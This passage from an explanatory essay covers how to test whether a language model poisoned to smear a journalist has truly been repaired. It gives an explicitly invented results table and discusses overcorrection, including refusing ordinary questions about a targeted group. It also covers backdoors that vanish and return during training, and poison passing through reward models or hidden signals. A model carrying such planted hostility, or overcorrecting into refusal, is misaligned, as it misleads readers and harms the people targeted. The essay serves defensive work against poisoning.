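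The obvious check is to repeat the name-swap test that exposed the hostility. The aim is to match a clean control model, which may be quite different from having no hostile answers at all. These invented figures show how two repairs might turn out for Varnhoek:

| Answers about her | Clean control | Poisoned model | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 4% | 45% | 5% | 0% |
| Neutral | 70% | 40% | 69% | 25% |
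| Flattering | 16% | 5% | 17% | 60% |
| Refuses or changes the subject | 10% | 10% | 9% | 15% |

Repair B has the better score for hostility but is clearly the worse repair. The model now promotes the woman it used to smear, and it doesn't tell readers about the correction she once had to print. A perfect score is itself a warning sign, because if the control is hostile in 4% of its answers, a similar model has only about a one in 200,000 chance of giving no hostile answers in 300.

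Refusals need their own row because the attack success rate used by Hughes and colleagues does not count them. A model that declined 290 of 300 questions about Varnhoek and answered the other ten fairly would score 0%. If the target is a religious or ethnic group, an overcorrected model could refuse ordinary questions about the group's festivals or history, which would harm the people the repair was meant to protect.

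The retest should also cover more than Varnhoek's full name. For their attack on Musk, Hughes and colleagues listed aliases such as "the Tesla CEO" and "the X owner", and wrote questions that ranged from direct ones to comparisons, recommendations and passing mentions. A tester could do the same for Varnhoek with her surname alone, common misspellings, "the reporter who broke the harbour story" and questions in other languages. It makes sense to keep some of these out of the repair data. If the model is fair to "Ilse Varnhoek" but still hostile to the harbour reporter, the repair has changed how it responds to her name without removing its hostility to her.

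The tester should also include people similar to the target, because both the planted behaviour and the repair can spread to them. A model trained to flatter one journalist may start to flatter all journalists. The tester should check for false claims separately from tone.

Establishing whether the hostility is gone or only suppressed is the hardest part. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that backdoors sometimes disappeared early in the repair training and returned as it continued, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. One clean test at the end of a repair is therefore not enough to show that the hostility is gone. The developer should test again after every later round of training, and could also train a copy on unrelated data to see whether the hostility comes back.

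Another check could use the method of Kane and colleagues, which measures how fast a model learns to show a suspected behaviour openly. If a copy of the repaired model learns to give sneering answers about Varnhoek much faster than a copy of the control, some of the old hostility probably remains. Nobody appears to have tried this on a repaired model.

### Keeping it out of the next model

Repairing a model fixes only that model. The poison may still be in the dataset or on the web, and whoever wrote it may still have a copy. The developer therefore needs to use data attribution to trace the hostile answers to the training examples that caused them, and then trace those examples to a contractor, a shared dataset or a group of websites. Deleting the poisoned documents achieves little if the next crawl collects them again from the same addresses. Blocking the source is safer, as long as someone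 first checks that it isn't a legitimate newspaper that criticizes the targeted person or group.

If the poison was in the preference data, the reward model may also have learned to prefer hostile answers, and the next language model trained with it will learn to give them unless the developer retrains the reward model too. Text that the poisoned model wrote may also be unsafe to train on, even if it never mentions Varnhoek. Clarke and colleagues passed a habit of answering in German from one model to another through lists of numbers, in which a reader checking for hostile content would have found nothing to remove.
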